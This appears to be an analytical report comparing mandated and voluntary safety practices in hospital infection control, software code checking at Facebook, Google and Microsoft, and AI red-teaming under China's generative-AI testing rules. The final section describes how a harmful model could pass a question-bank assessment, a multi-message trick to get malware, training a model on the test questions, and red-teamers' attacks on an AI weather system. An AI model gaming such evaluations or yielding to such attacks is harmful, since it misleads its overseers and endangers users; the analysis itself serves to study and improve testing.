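The third part was persuading intensive care staff that they had a problem they could solve. Many had regarded these infections as a normal part of the job. At the workshops, the leaders told the story of Josie King, an eighteen-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates varied between units, which made it harder to argue that infections were unavoidable.

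Fourth, the programme changed working relationships at the bedside. A nurse watched each insertion, recorded whether the doctor followed the checklist, and was supposed to stop the procedure if not. Units could write their own checklists as long as they kept the main principles, the kind of adaptation Carroll and colleagues recommend.

The fifth mechanism was using data to put pressure on units to improve. Each unit reported its infections every month and saw how it compared with the others, whose names were hidden. The leaders didn't publish the rates, but many units displayed their own on noticeboards, and nobody wanted to be in the unit that wasn't improving.

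Finally, the programme had what the paper calls "hard edges". If a unit stopped sending data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that failed they asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. The leaders also encouraged nurses to phone them if a doctor insisted on continuing a badly done insertion. No nurse made that call, but several reported that threatening to do so was very effective. Some doctors phoned to complain that the programme was "fomenting revolution among nurses". Although the hospitals had volunteered for Keystone, it was mandatory for a doctor when a nurse told him to stop an insertion.

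This account is plausible, but nobody observed the units while Keystone was running, and people who led a successful programme may not be the best judges of why it succeeded. Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe their six mechanisms as well-informed hypotheses. They didn't try to explain why some units did better than others, which would have been one way to find out which mechanisms mattered.

### England's programme and the falling trend

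In 2008 the British government announced a national effort to repeat Michigan's success. The government's National Patient Safety Agency ran the programme, called Matching Michigan, from April 2009 to March 2011. Participation was voluntary, but almost every intensive care unit in England joined, in four groups with different starting dates. By the end, adult units averaged 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4. The first group had started at 3.7, so the rate seemed to have fallen by 60%.

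If every unit had started at once, this would probably have gone down as a triumph. The staggered start allowed a better test, which compares units in the programme with units still waiting:

programme's effect = change in units that have joined − change in units still waiting

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the infection rate in units that have joined the programme falls from 3.0 to 2.2 over six months, a fall of 0.8. If the rate in the waiting units also falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the programme's effect is −0.8 − (−0.8) = 0, and the whole improvement is secular trend. If the rate in the waiting units falls only to 2.7, the trend accounts for 0.3 of the improvement and the programme for the other 0.5.

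England's actual figures resembled the first case. Each new group started with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell at the same pace as the infections it did target.

The test is imperfect because the waiting units knew they would be joining the programme, and its materials were already public. A unit due to join in six months might have started early. If so, the programme helped the waiting units too, and subtracting their improvement hides some of its benefit. Dixon-Woods and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the 2013 paper. The test detected no extra benefit, but a modest one could still have existed.

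The same suspicion applies to Keystone, which had no waiting units for comparison. However, its early results were probably too sudden for a trend like England's to explain alone. England's rate fell by about 60% in roughly a year and a half. At that pace, Michigan's rate would have fallen by about 15% in the first three months, but it fell by 70%. A change in how carefully units counted infections could also produce a sudden drop, so the cause remains uncertain.

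### Inside the English units

While Matching Michigan was running, researchers visited 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part. They observed for about 910 hours, interviewed 98 staff, and telephoned 29 people who had attended the training. One author of the resulting paper was the programme's senior clinical lead, but the others did the analysis independently of him. The interviews leaned towards senior staff. According to *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, which uses the same fieldwork, 34 of the 98 were consultants (senior doctors) and only 8 were staff nurses.

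Of the 17 participating units, the programme transformed one, boosted existing work in five and had little impact on the other eleven. Dixon-Woods and colleagues sorted the units mainly by how much staff credited the programme for what they did, so these numbers don't measure how well the units prevented infections. Some of the eleven low-impact units followed the recommended practices very well, but had been doing so before the programme.

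The observers found the basic practices in use nearly everywhere, including at the two units that hadn't joined. Staff routinely used chlorhexidine, and their handwashing was consistently good. This is better evidence than Ontario's compliance reports because the researchers watched staff at work. However, they didn't use a structured audit, and people may wash their hands more carefully in front of a visitor. There were exceptions. One junior doctor described putting in lines with "just a pair of gloves" because a particular consultant did it that way and arguing would have made the rest of the day miserable.

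The parts of the programme meant to change how people worked together fared much worse. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use the checklist during the insertion, rather than fill it in afterwards, and only two consistently used it that way. Three units distributed the safety culture survey. Every unit was supposed to have a local safety team, but one team met only by email, and many others mainly produced infection figures. The units seem to have shown ritual compliance with the new programme while mostly following the older, simpler practices quite faithfully.

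At the transformed unit, earlier attempts to reduce infections had mostly failed, and staff didn't think their rate was bad until they started counting. A young consultant then built a team of doctors and nurses. He had senior nurses observe each insertion, including those by consultants, and interrupt if something was wrong, so that junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone. The unit's reported rate fell from a high level to zero. Its staff described Matching Michigan, the government programme that others resented, as the first programme that the unit itself owned.

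In the five boosted units, local leaders had already made progress but had met resistance. They used the programme's official status to ask for money and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. A senior nurse told an interviewer that it was "merely a hook" for things her team already wanted to do. Staff at the Veterans hospitals had found their mandate useful for similar reasons. A mandate may therefore strengthen local ownership where some already exists, because people who care about a practice can use outside authority to overcome resistance from colleagues.

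### Why staff felt it was imposed

The two programmes recommended similar practices, but they differed in several other ways.

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | University and state hospital association | Government agency |
| Contact between units | Weekly calls for six weeks, then regular calls and a workshop every six months | Two training days for each group; conference calls stopped after poor attendance |
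| Counting infections | Programme asked for infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit chose its own method |
| The practices | A new checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
| Starting rate per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group |

Matching Michigan's leaders included respected clinicians, among them a former president of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine. The organisers promised to use infection data only for learning. But the agency belonged to the health ministry, and hospital staff had spent years dealing with the ministry's infection targets. Some suspected that managers would eventually use the figures to shame them. One consultant said the same measures would have been more welcome from a professional society, but this programme "was dumped on top of us from above".

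Managers sometimes confirmed these suspicions. At one hospital, executives sent emails demanding to know why a unit hadn't submitted its data, and a senior nurse said that staff went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how doctors inserted lines. Keystone's leaders had also chased missing data through chief executives, but Keystone's members met regularly and had chosen their obligations. English units barely met after the training days, so they had little chance to feel part of a common effort or to learn that other units did things better.

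Many staff also thought they had already solved the problem. A consultant said the only change for his unit was "wearing a hat basically", and many doctors saw little evidence that hats helped. In one unit somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". This view was sometimes fair, because in any given month almost two-thirds of units across the programme reported no infections and so could not improve their rate.

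But staff in several places dismissed high rates as bad data, while others took low rates as proof that they needn't change, without counting carefully enough to know. The Health Foundation, the charity that funded the research, warns in its summary, *Lining Up* (2013), that hospitals counted infections so inconsistently that comparisons between them were unreliable. Units also differed widely in how often they sent blood for testing, and a unit that tests less will tend to find fewer infections. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a national collaboration began in 2011 to create a standard surveillance system in response to the programme's findings.

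These differences occurred together, so nobody can say how much of the disappointing result was due to government leadership. English units also had less contact with one another, less to learn and less room to improve. Evidence from elsewhere in Europe suggests that room to improve matters a good deal. Clack, Zingg and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing infection prevention practices across European hospitals*, studied six of the 14 hospitals in a randomised trial of similar measures. Those that started with high infection rates achieved large reductions, while those that started with low rates had no significant fall.

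Hospitals that chose to take part in that trial didn't always follow its protocol closely either. Each hospital received money for a half-time nurse, which was a large part of the attraction. One hospital that had long promoted hand hygiene had hoped to be assigned the catheter measures but was assigned hand hygiene. Its infection-control staff used the nurse partly for their own priorities, such as getting rid of long sleeves. Hospitals whose aims matched the trial's followed the protocol more closely.

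### The infection targets that came first

England had earlier relied mainly on voluntary reporting of hospital infections. In 2000 the National Audit Office criticised this system and found that hospitals had come to see infections as regrettable but tolerable. The government made reporting compulsory in 2001 for bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, and in 2004 for *Clostridium difficile*, which infects the gut. It also set a target of halving MRSA bloodstream infections by 2008, according to *Are There Better Methods of Monitoring MRSA Control than Bacteraemia Surveillance?*. A 2006 law gave inspectors new powers, and that year chief executives became personally responsible for the accuracy of their hospitals' infection data. By 2009 some hospitals could lose part of their income if they couldn't show that they complied.

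Reported MRSA bloodstream infections then fell by 87%, from 7,291 in 2001/02 to 924 in 2012/13, according to *Zero tolerance for healthcare-associated MRSA bacteraemia*. Cases of *C. difficile* in patients over 65 fell by 54% between 2006 and 2010, from more than 55,600 to about 25,500. *A comparison of the nationally important infection prevention and control documents* reports that MRSA infections had levelled off by March 2018 but had not returned to their earlier peak.

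These figures support a very different reading of Matching Michigan. The measures against MRSA included standard steps for looking after catheters, and the health ministry had promoted the central-line practices heavily since 2007. Compulsion could therefore have produced much of the improvement that made the later programme seem unnecessary. Targets and inspections would then partly explain the low starting rate and the falling trend, but they would also have caused the resentment. A comparison that starts in 2009 includes the resentment but leaves out most of the improvement.

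In *Qualitative study of views and experiences of performance management for healthcare-associated infections*, Brewster, Tarrant and Dixon-Woods (2016) examined how hospital staff felt about the targets. They used 139 interviews, 98 of them from the intensive care study, so their findings aren't independent of that study. The other 41 came from two hospitals and covered a wider range of wards.

Some staff credited the targets, arguing that hospitals would not have changed without outside pressure because nobody inside had made infection control a priority. An infection-control nurse described the targets as "very top-down", with fines and public shaming, and added, "And they worked." Hospital boards began to discuss infections and pay for prevention, and it became clearer who was responsible for each case. A matron said more people now felt ownership of the work and understood that it mattered.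 At one hospital, wards worked through a series of standards to earn an infection-control accreditation, and an executive said they were really proud of it. If these accounts are right, the targets produced some local ownership of infection control, even though they made staff suspicious of the next government programme.

The same interviews contain plenty of evidence of harm. A consultant compared the investigations that followed infections to "a witch-hunt", and a microbiologist said the hospital's board came down heavily on him after a single case of *C. difficile* in intensive care. Nurses resented having to police doctors, and doctors resented managers who they thought lacked relevant expertise. Several interviewees worried that targets drew attention away from infections that nobody counted. Brewster and colleagues note that MRSA accounted for only 2% of infections acquired in healthcare.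 They link the focus on MRSA to *C. difficile* outbreaks at Stoke Mandeville Hospital from 2003 to 2005, when hospitals had no target for *C. difficile*. Staff also recognised that punishment could taint later efforts, including voluntary ones.

The evidence for the targets has the same weakness as the evidence for Matching Michigan, but to a greater degree, because every English hospital faced the targets and there were no waiting hospitals to compare. The 87% fall in MRSA may include a secular trend. *Prospective genomic surveillance of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) associated with bloodstream infection* concludes that surveillance and prevention probably played a major role, but leaves open whether changes in the epidemiology of MRSA contributed. Hospitals that expect punishment for infections also have a reason to report fewer of them, though under-reporting seems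 unlikely to account for most of a fall this large.

The evidence for central lines is even thinner. England had no national figures before 2009, so we can't trace the rate through the years of targets. These infections were becoming rarer in other countries too, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 years of data in which rates began to fall sharply in 1990, long before England's rules. Financial penalties also have a poor record. Brewster and colleagues cite two American studies which found that refusing to pay hospitals for treating preventable infections had no measurable effect on infection rates. If compulsion worked in England, it probably did so by bringing attention, money and clear responsibility, and the fines may have added little.

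Even so, the counter-reading fits the observations better than the simple explanation that a government programme failed because staff didn't see it as their own. The practices that the government had pushed for years were in daily use, both in units that resented Matching Michigan and in units that liked it. The newer practices, which asked people to reflect on their own mistakes and let nurses challenge doctors, didn't take hold. A manager can check whether a unit stocks chlorhexidine, but it is much harder to order a junior nurse to feel safe interrupting a consultant, and years of blame had probably made that harder still.

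It isn't clear how many infections this loss of goodwill led to. It probably led to almost none in a unit that already had very few. It may have led to more in the units that dismissed their own bad figures, since the transformed unit had also believed it was doing well until it counted its infections and took the result seriously.

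## Code checkers and security rules at Facebook, Google and Microsoft

The hospital programmes differed in leadership, training and starting point all at once. Facebook came much closer to changing only one thing, which was how its engineers received warnings from a code-checking tool. They fixed almost none of the warnings that arrived as a list of assigned tasks, but over 70% of those the same tool posted during code review. Facebook doesn't seem to have required engineers to act on the warnings in either case, so the comparison shows that fit with daily work matters but doesn't show that mandates fail. Google and Microsoft did make some checks compulsory, and few engineers at Google seem to have minded.

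### Infer at Facebook

Static analysis tools read source code without running it and warn of likely faults, such as a line that will crash an app if a value is missing. Some warnings are false alarms, and tuning a tool to give fewer of them usually makes it miss more real faults. Engineers have to review each warning and decide whether to act, so even an excellent tool doesn't help if they ignore it.

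Facebook's code checker, Infer, came from a startup that the company bought in 2013. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes its first use there. The Infer team ran it every night on all of Facebook's Android code, reviewed the results by hand, and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none of them, although the team thought that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

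The team then connected Infer to code review. Facebook engineers must submit each code change to colleagues, who comment on it before it joins the main codebase. Infer now checked each change, usually within about 15 minutes, and posted its warnings among the reviewers' comments. The analysis and the false-alarm rate were the same as before, but the share of warnings that engineers fixed rose to over 70%. An earlier Facebook post gave a figure of around 80%.

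Engineers gave the team two explanations. To deal with a warning about unrelated code, an engineer has to put aside her current problem, whereas during review she is already thinking about the code. A warning about a change she has just made also probably concerns her, while the person who caused an old fault may have left the company. Delay also slows the repair itself. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), engineers can fix a fault in minutes while writing the code and in hours during review, but may need days once the code is in use.

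Twenty or thirty warnings is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this wide. A bigger problem is that the two sets of warnings concerned different faults. The nightly list covered existing code, where tests and crashes would already have exposed many of the worst faults. The review comments normally covered only faults that a change had just introduced. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, found a similar difference in a survey. Google engineers considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were building a program to be real, but only 21% of those flagged in code that had already passed review. Facebook's engineers may have ignored the list partly because the faults on it mattered less.

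The fix rate is also an imperfect sign of how much engineers value a check. While the Infer team was developing a check for concurrency faults, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another, some Android engineers heard about it and asked for it early because they needed it to redesign their app. The team changed its plans to suit them. Even though its future users had helped shape the check, engineers fixed only about 50% of its warnings, compared with over 70% for Infer's general checks.

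A list of suspected faults can work when it is someone's job to read it. Facebook's security engineers use a second tool, Zoncolan, which lists suspected security faults across more than 100 million lines of code. They go through the list and send the important ones to product teams, with advice on how to fix them. Zoncolan also checks new changes, and the security engineer on duty can block one. Over six months, Facebook dealt with 122 severe faults through the list and 211 during review. Infer's list may therefore have failed partly because the engineers who received it had other work to do and nobody with authority was insisting that they act on it.

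### Google's dashboards and its complaint button

Google tried and failed three times to introduce FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java. In 2006 a small team began running it every night and put the results on a dashboard that few engineers visited. The team then picked out the important warnings by hand and filed bug reports. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers joined a company-wide "Fixit" week to work through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Sadowski and colleagues concluded that many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix.

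Google's third attempt put FindBugs warnings into code review, but it still failed. Engineers lost confidence in the tool after seeing too many warnings they considered wrong or pointless. They could also set their own filters, so two people working on the same code might see different warnings. Google dropped the arrangement in 2011, when it replaced its review software. The failure qualifies the lesson from Facebook, since showing a warning at the right moment evidently isn't enough if engineers have learned to distrust it.

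Tricorder, the system that eventually succeeded, also shows its results during code review, but it lets engineers object. A reviewer who agrees with a warning can click "Please fix". A reviewer or author who doesn't can click "Not useful", which sends a complaint to the team responsible for the check. If the ratio of complaints to fix requests goes above 10%, the Tricorder team switches the check off until its authors improve it. (Sadowski and colleagues admit that they chose the 10% figure somewhat arbitrarily.)

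By January 2018 Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and people clicked "Not useful" 250 times, or about once for every 20 "Please fix" clicks. The share of unwelcome warnings is probably higher than this ratio, because engineers can ignore a warning without clicking anything.

Even mistaken complaints can improve a check. About once a week, someone complained that a check on a text-formatting function had miscounted the values in the code. The count was always right, but the engineers were using formatting codes that the function didn't accept. The team rewrote the warning to say which code it did accept, and the complaints stopped. Engineers can also contribute their own checks. Of Tricorder's 146 analysis tools, 125 came from outside the team that runs it, which is much closer to local ownership than the Fixit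 was.

Sadowski and colleagues write that there is "typically no mandate from management" to use these tools, but an individual engineer may have less choice than this suggests. Google requires a review of every change, and reviewers usually withhold approval until the engineer has dealt with all their comments, including automated ones they have endorsed by clicking "Please fix". That click therefore turns an optional warning into something close to an instruction from a colleague.

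Google also has checks that nobody can ignore. A compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, can issue warnings or errors, but only errors stop the program from building. Google engineers ignored the warnings, so the compiler teams turned some of them into errors. To make these mandatory checks easier to accept, the teams find every existing case in Google's code before they switch on a new error, write the fixes themselves and send them to the code's owners for approval. They accept only checks that are easy to understand and never stop correct code. When they surveyed engineers who had received these fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected. Some teams have asked for checks that block changes to their own code.

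Google's engineers ignored optional warnings but accepted compiler errors, which they had to fix. This is good evidence that people don't always resist mandates, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A compiler error appears while the engineer is still working on the code, usually comes with a suggested fix, and is almost never wrong. Sadowski and colleagues point out that many serious faults can't be handled this way, because no tool can detect them reliably or correct them automatically.

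### Microsoft's compulsory lifecycle

Microsoft tried to make engineers do the harder parts as well. In January 2002, after a series of security flaws in its products, co-founder Bill Gates sent all full-time staff a memo saying that when security conflicted with new features, "we need to choose security". The Register, which printed the memo, suspected a "PR smokescreen". But Microsoft followed it with a security "standdown", in which product teams took security training and searched their code for flaws. Gates said this cost over $100 million, according to *What security push?*, a sceptical post from CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University.

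Microsoft's security specialists then persuaded senior management to make the approach permanent. The company launched the Security Development Lifecycle in July 2004, according to Steve Lipner, one of its leaders, in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The security team came up with the lifecycle, but product engineers had to follow it. Annual training was "absolutely mandatory", his colleague Michael Howard said in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, and Howard's team tracked compliance up to vice presidents.

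Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe six stages:

1. **Requirements.** The central security team assigns the product team an adviser, or "security buddy", who stays until release.
2. **Design.** Engineers carry out threat modelling: they list what an attacker might want, how he could reach it, and what would stop him.
3. **Implementation.** They follow coding standards, review code by hand, run static analysis tools, and feed the program deliberately malformed input, which is called fuzzing.
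4. **Verification.** Once the software is functionally complete, the team holds a "security push", an extra round of reviews and tests that includes code from earlier versions.
5. **Release.** The central security team conducts a Final Security Review.
6. **Support.** After release, Microsoft responds to reports of new flaws and looks for their causes.

Microsoft thus required teams to use the same general kind of tool that Facebook's engineers later ignored, but it built that use into their schedules. The final review of major products includes penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. Lipner and Howard treat this testing as a check on the earlier stages rather than the way to find flaws. If the testers find many flaws, the product team is supposed to return to the stage that failed. This avoids some of the trouble that late testing caused the Chinese red-teamers.

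The final review can hold up a release, though executives have the final say. Under the 2012 version of the rules in Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a product can pass, pass with agreed exceptions, or go to higher management. In the third case, the adviser can't approve the product, and the team can't release it until it meets the requirements or executives decide what to do. A team that falsely claims to have passed, or to be exempt, fails at once, and the matter goes to senior executives.

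Microsoft also made the mandate easier to follow. Howard recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that product teams often complained that early versions were too centred on Windows. The security team therefore let requirements vary by product. Microsoft normally introduced new requirements only every six months, with three months' notice, so that teams could plan for them. A team that couldn't meet a requirement could ask for an exception, which applied only to that team. This gives engineers less influence than they have at Google, where enough complaints about a Tricorder check get it switched off for everyone.

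### Evidence that Windows became safer

Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system that Microsoft built using most of the lifecycle's steps. eWeek reported 24 security bulletins for it, against 62 for its predecessor, Windows 2000. Microsoft claimed 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year after release. Over the first two and a half years, Microsoft counted 49 vulnerabilities of all kinds, down 42% from 84. Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to make conclusive claims from such small samples.

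Microsoft also released Windows Server 2003 more than a year before the lifecycle became compulsory in July 2004, so these figures measure the effort that followed Gates's memo, when teams had his personal backing and months of attention. Management ordered that effort too, but a permanent rule may have less effect once the urgency has passed. The figures may also partly reflect a general decline. Microsoft's bulletins for all its products fell from 72 to 51 to 45 in successive years, although the security pushes probably caused part of that fall.

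The later comparison between Windows Vista and Windows XP looks equally good but has its own problems. Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* reports 66 vulnerabilities for Vista in its first year, including 30 that Microsoft hadn't yet fixed, against 122 for XP. Wilson worked on Windows at Microsoft, and he credits both the lifecycle and new protective features in Vista. SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* quotes a critic who pointed out that far fewer people had adopted Vista, so attackers had less reason to look for flaws in it.

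Any count of this kind measures the flaws that people have found, which depends on how hard they looked. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in a computing journal, adds that engineers who suffer for every mistake they admit will stop admitting mistakes. An analyst told eWeek that counts made him nervous because they put pressure on a company to manipulate them. English hospitals faced the same temptation to manipulate their infection figures.

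Microsoft could have answered some of these doubts by publishing data on how well teams carried out the lifecycle, such as how thorough their threat models were or how often advisers refused approval. Lipner and Howard describe internal measures of this but report no results. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* argued that the company should tell outsiders more about how well the process was working.

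Even so, the lifecycle probably helped. Computerworld's *Microsoft Vista most secure Windows* reports that two outside analysts who doubted the value of bug counts still accepted that Vista was more secure than XP, and one called it a "major" improvement. It is much less clear how much of this came from making the lifecycle mandatory rather than from the money, training and expert help that came with it.

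The rule also did not guarantee lasting attention to security. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government panel, judged that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" (quoted in Schneier, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). It also found that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the ethos of the Gates memo, as CRN's *Microsoft’s ‘Inadequate’ Security Behind Cloud Email Breach* reports.

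The lifecycle had been compulsory throughout, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It can't fairly be blamed for the whole breach, since the investigation never established how the hackers got the key, and the lifecycle mainly governs how teams build software. But the case suggests that a rule can stay mandatory while managers become less committed to its purpose. Microsoft's leaders responded by increasing the pressure on staff, making security part of every employee's annual performance review, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for 11 months.

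### Fit with daily work and its limits

The practices differ in when they reach engineers, whether engineers can refuse them, and whether they can stop the work.

| Practice | When it reaches engineers | Can engineers refuse it? | Can it stop their work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer, assigned list | After the code is in use | Yes, by ignoring it | No | Almost nothing fixed |
| Infer, code review | Just after they write a change | Yes, by ignoring it | No | Over 70% fixed |
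| FindBugs dashboard | After the code is in use | Yes, by not looking | No | Little use |
| Tricorder | During code review | Yes, and complaints can switch off a check | Only if a reviewer or team insists | Over 5,000 fix requests a day |
| Google compiler errors | While they build the program | No | Yes | All existing cases fixed before launch |
| Microsoft lifecycle | At every stage | Only with an approved exception | Yes, unless executives overrule it | Fewer known flaws, cause uncertain |

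Among the code checkers, timing and accuracy predict success much better than whether the checks were compulsory. Engineers used optional checks that were usually right and reached them at a convenient moment, and they accepted compulsory checks with the same qualities. They ignored optional lists. Fit with daily work can matter more than who required the practice. The right to reject a bad check probably helps too, but Tricorder improved several things at once, so we can't tell from its success how much.

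Microsoft's lifecycle is harder to classify, because threat modelling takes far more effort than correcting a flagged line. No one has compared compulsory and optional versions of it in similar teams. However, the lifecycle also covers old code, which tools that check only new changes rarely flag, even when they fit easily into an engineer's work. Howard writes in Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing* that age is the best indicator of how many vulnerabilities a piece of code may contain, because engineers wrote old code with weaker tools and less knowledge of attacks.

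Microsoft designed the security push to force teams to review old code. Facebook still runs Infer on its whole codebase for occasional "fixathons", and Google's compiler teams fix old code themselves before they add a new compiler error. Reviewing old code interrupts an engineer's current work, so it may not get done unless somebody orders it or dedicates people to it.

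## Red-teaming of AI models where it is required and where it is optional

Google's compulsory checks worked partly because compiler errors are almost never wrong. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is much harder, but China requires companies to test for this when they register a public AI service. Its rules set a minimum that covers many kinds of harm but none in depth, and some red-teamers there say their employers wanted to do no more than that. The evidence on optional red-teaming shows mostly that it is uncommon, and it is often narrow, so it does not establish that companies test more deeply when they choose to do it.

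### China's testing rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which six other government bodies signed, took effect on 15 August 2023. According to Zou and Zhang, a legal scholar and a media scholar, the measures apply to services open to the public and focus particularly on the safety of their output. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the details in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes this document as the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures.

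Under TC260's rules, a company could assess its own service or hire an outside agency, and it submitted the assessment report when it registered. If the company assessed its own service, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign the report.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) turned these requirements into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and kept the main numbers. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. A catalogue of Chinese standards lists it as recommended, not compulsory. But one of the standard's stated purposes is to support the registration and testing of services, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble registering.

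The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting violence or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are types of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, including rights to privacy and to physical and mental health. The last two, seriously inaccurate answers and useless ones, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

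| What the company prepares or tests | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 terms, including 200 for each "core values" risk and 100 for each type of discrimination; weekly updates |
| Bank of test questions | 2,000 questions, including 50 for each of those 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14; monthly updates |
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank | 90% free of all 31 risks |
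| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

Without the limit on refusals, a model could pass by refusing every question. The questions a model should answer have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious company might prefer its chatbot to avoid.

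Testing a model with a question bank is closer to an exam than to an attack, because the questions are written beforehand and don't change when the model resists, as a good red-teamer's approach would. But companies write their own questions, so a team could build its bank by attacking the model and keeping everything that worked. In 2024, TC260 also let companies use measures that departed from its document if they explained them in detail and proved that they were just as effective.

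Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, which gives these companies some influence over the practice. But a tester who receives the finished list may have no more say in it than a nurse who received Ontario's checklist by email.

### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose a company builds a bank of 2,000 questions, of which 20, the minimum, concern harm to people's physical or mental health. Its assessors draw 1,000 questions at random, so about ten of them will be about health. The model gives a harmful answer to all ten of these and to 40 of the other 990:

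pass rate = (1,000 − 50) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

The model failed every question about health but still passes comfortably, because the 90% mark applies to all the risks together. It could fail every question on ten risks with as many questions as this one and still reach 90% if it answered everything else correctly. The refusal test might not reveal the problem, since it only has to cover the "core values" and discrimination risks.

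A separate pass mark for each risk would help, but ten questions are too few to make one reliable. A model that gives harmful answers to one health question in five would get at least nine out of ten right about 38% of the time.

Harms outside the bank are a bigger problem. Suppose the bank contains only single questions, and users discover that the same model will write malware if they spread the request over six innocent-looking messages. The model scores 95% however often it falls for this trick, and raising the pass mark wouldn't reveal the weakness because no question tests for it.

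TC260 told companies to watch for malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but none of these is among the 31 risks. A conscientious company could test for them under a catch-all category for illegal content, but a company that only wanted to register could probably leave them out.

Training can make the score even less informative. The 2025 standard suggests, among other measures, using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. This is sensible, but if the same questions come up in the formal assessment, the company may mainly have taught its model the answers. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ from the old ones in more than wording.

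### What red-teamers in China described

The best available account of how people test in practice is the interview study by Ren and colleagues, though its 17 participants had quite different jobs. Five were red-teamers inside technology companies, three were engineers who also did red-teaming, two worked for outside red-teaming firms, and five were university researchers. The others were a product manager and an expert in crisis management. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

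Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Ren and colleagues identify resistance, inertia and mediocrity as tendencies that then limit what red-teaming can achieve.

Resistance here means that an organisation refuses to make the changes a finding calls for. One red-teamer from an outside firm worked on a weather-forecasting system. His team first got it to invent weather disasters with entertaining details, which the organisation's leaders thought might work as social media promotion. But the team also broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

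Inertia is a failure to look hard in the right places. In-house red-teamers know how their colleagues trained the model, so they tend to look for the faults that this training would suggest, which their colleagues have also prepared for. In another project, a manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already described online, because engineers "would have fixed it already". The engineers may have done so, but someone would need to try the old attacks to confirm it.

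Mediocrity means that a company fixes problems only as far as it must to avoid punishment. Examples include the testers with fixed keyword lists and the engineer whose firm aimed to be "the second least" compliant. She said the firm chose that aim because violations were so common in the industry that regulators were unlikely to single it out. A firm might choose differently if it expected inspectors to attack its chatbot themselves.

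Of the testing failures Ren and colleagues describe, only mediocrity has much to do with outside rules. Leaders can silence a red team whether or not the law requires one, and insiders can share blind spots even on a project they chose. Ren and colleagues don't sort their cases by whether a law required the testing, and they have no comparison group of people who red-team by choice. Their study therefore can't show that requiring testing makes it worse, though it does identify some of the ways testing goes wrong.

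The weather project may be an argument for a stronger mandate, since a team that could block a release would have been harder to silence. Microsoft's security advisers can do this unless executives overrule them. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up had some similar support from outside her company. Her team's early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, so her company couldn't simply ignore them. This also put the team under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

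The study also describes a red-teaming practice that spread without anyone ordering it. Eleven of the 15 people in the main round of interviews had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their work. One tester needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to attack a model, and realised that ChatGPT could write many versions of a single false story. His whole team adopted the method after he suggested it, and the red team began to lead exercises that the defenders had previously led. As with Facebook's code checker, people readily used a tool that solved a problem they already had.

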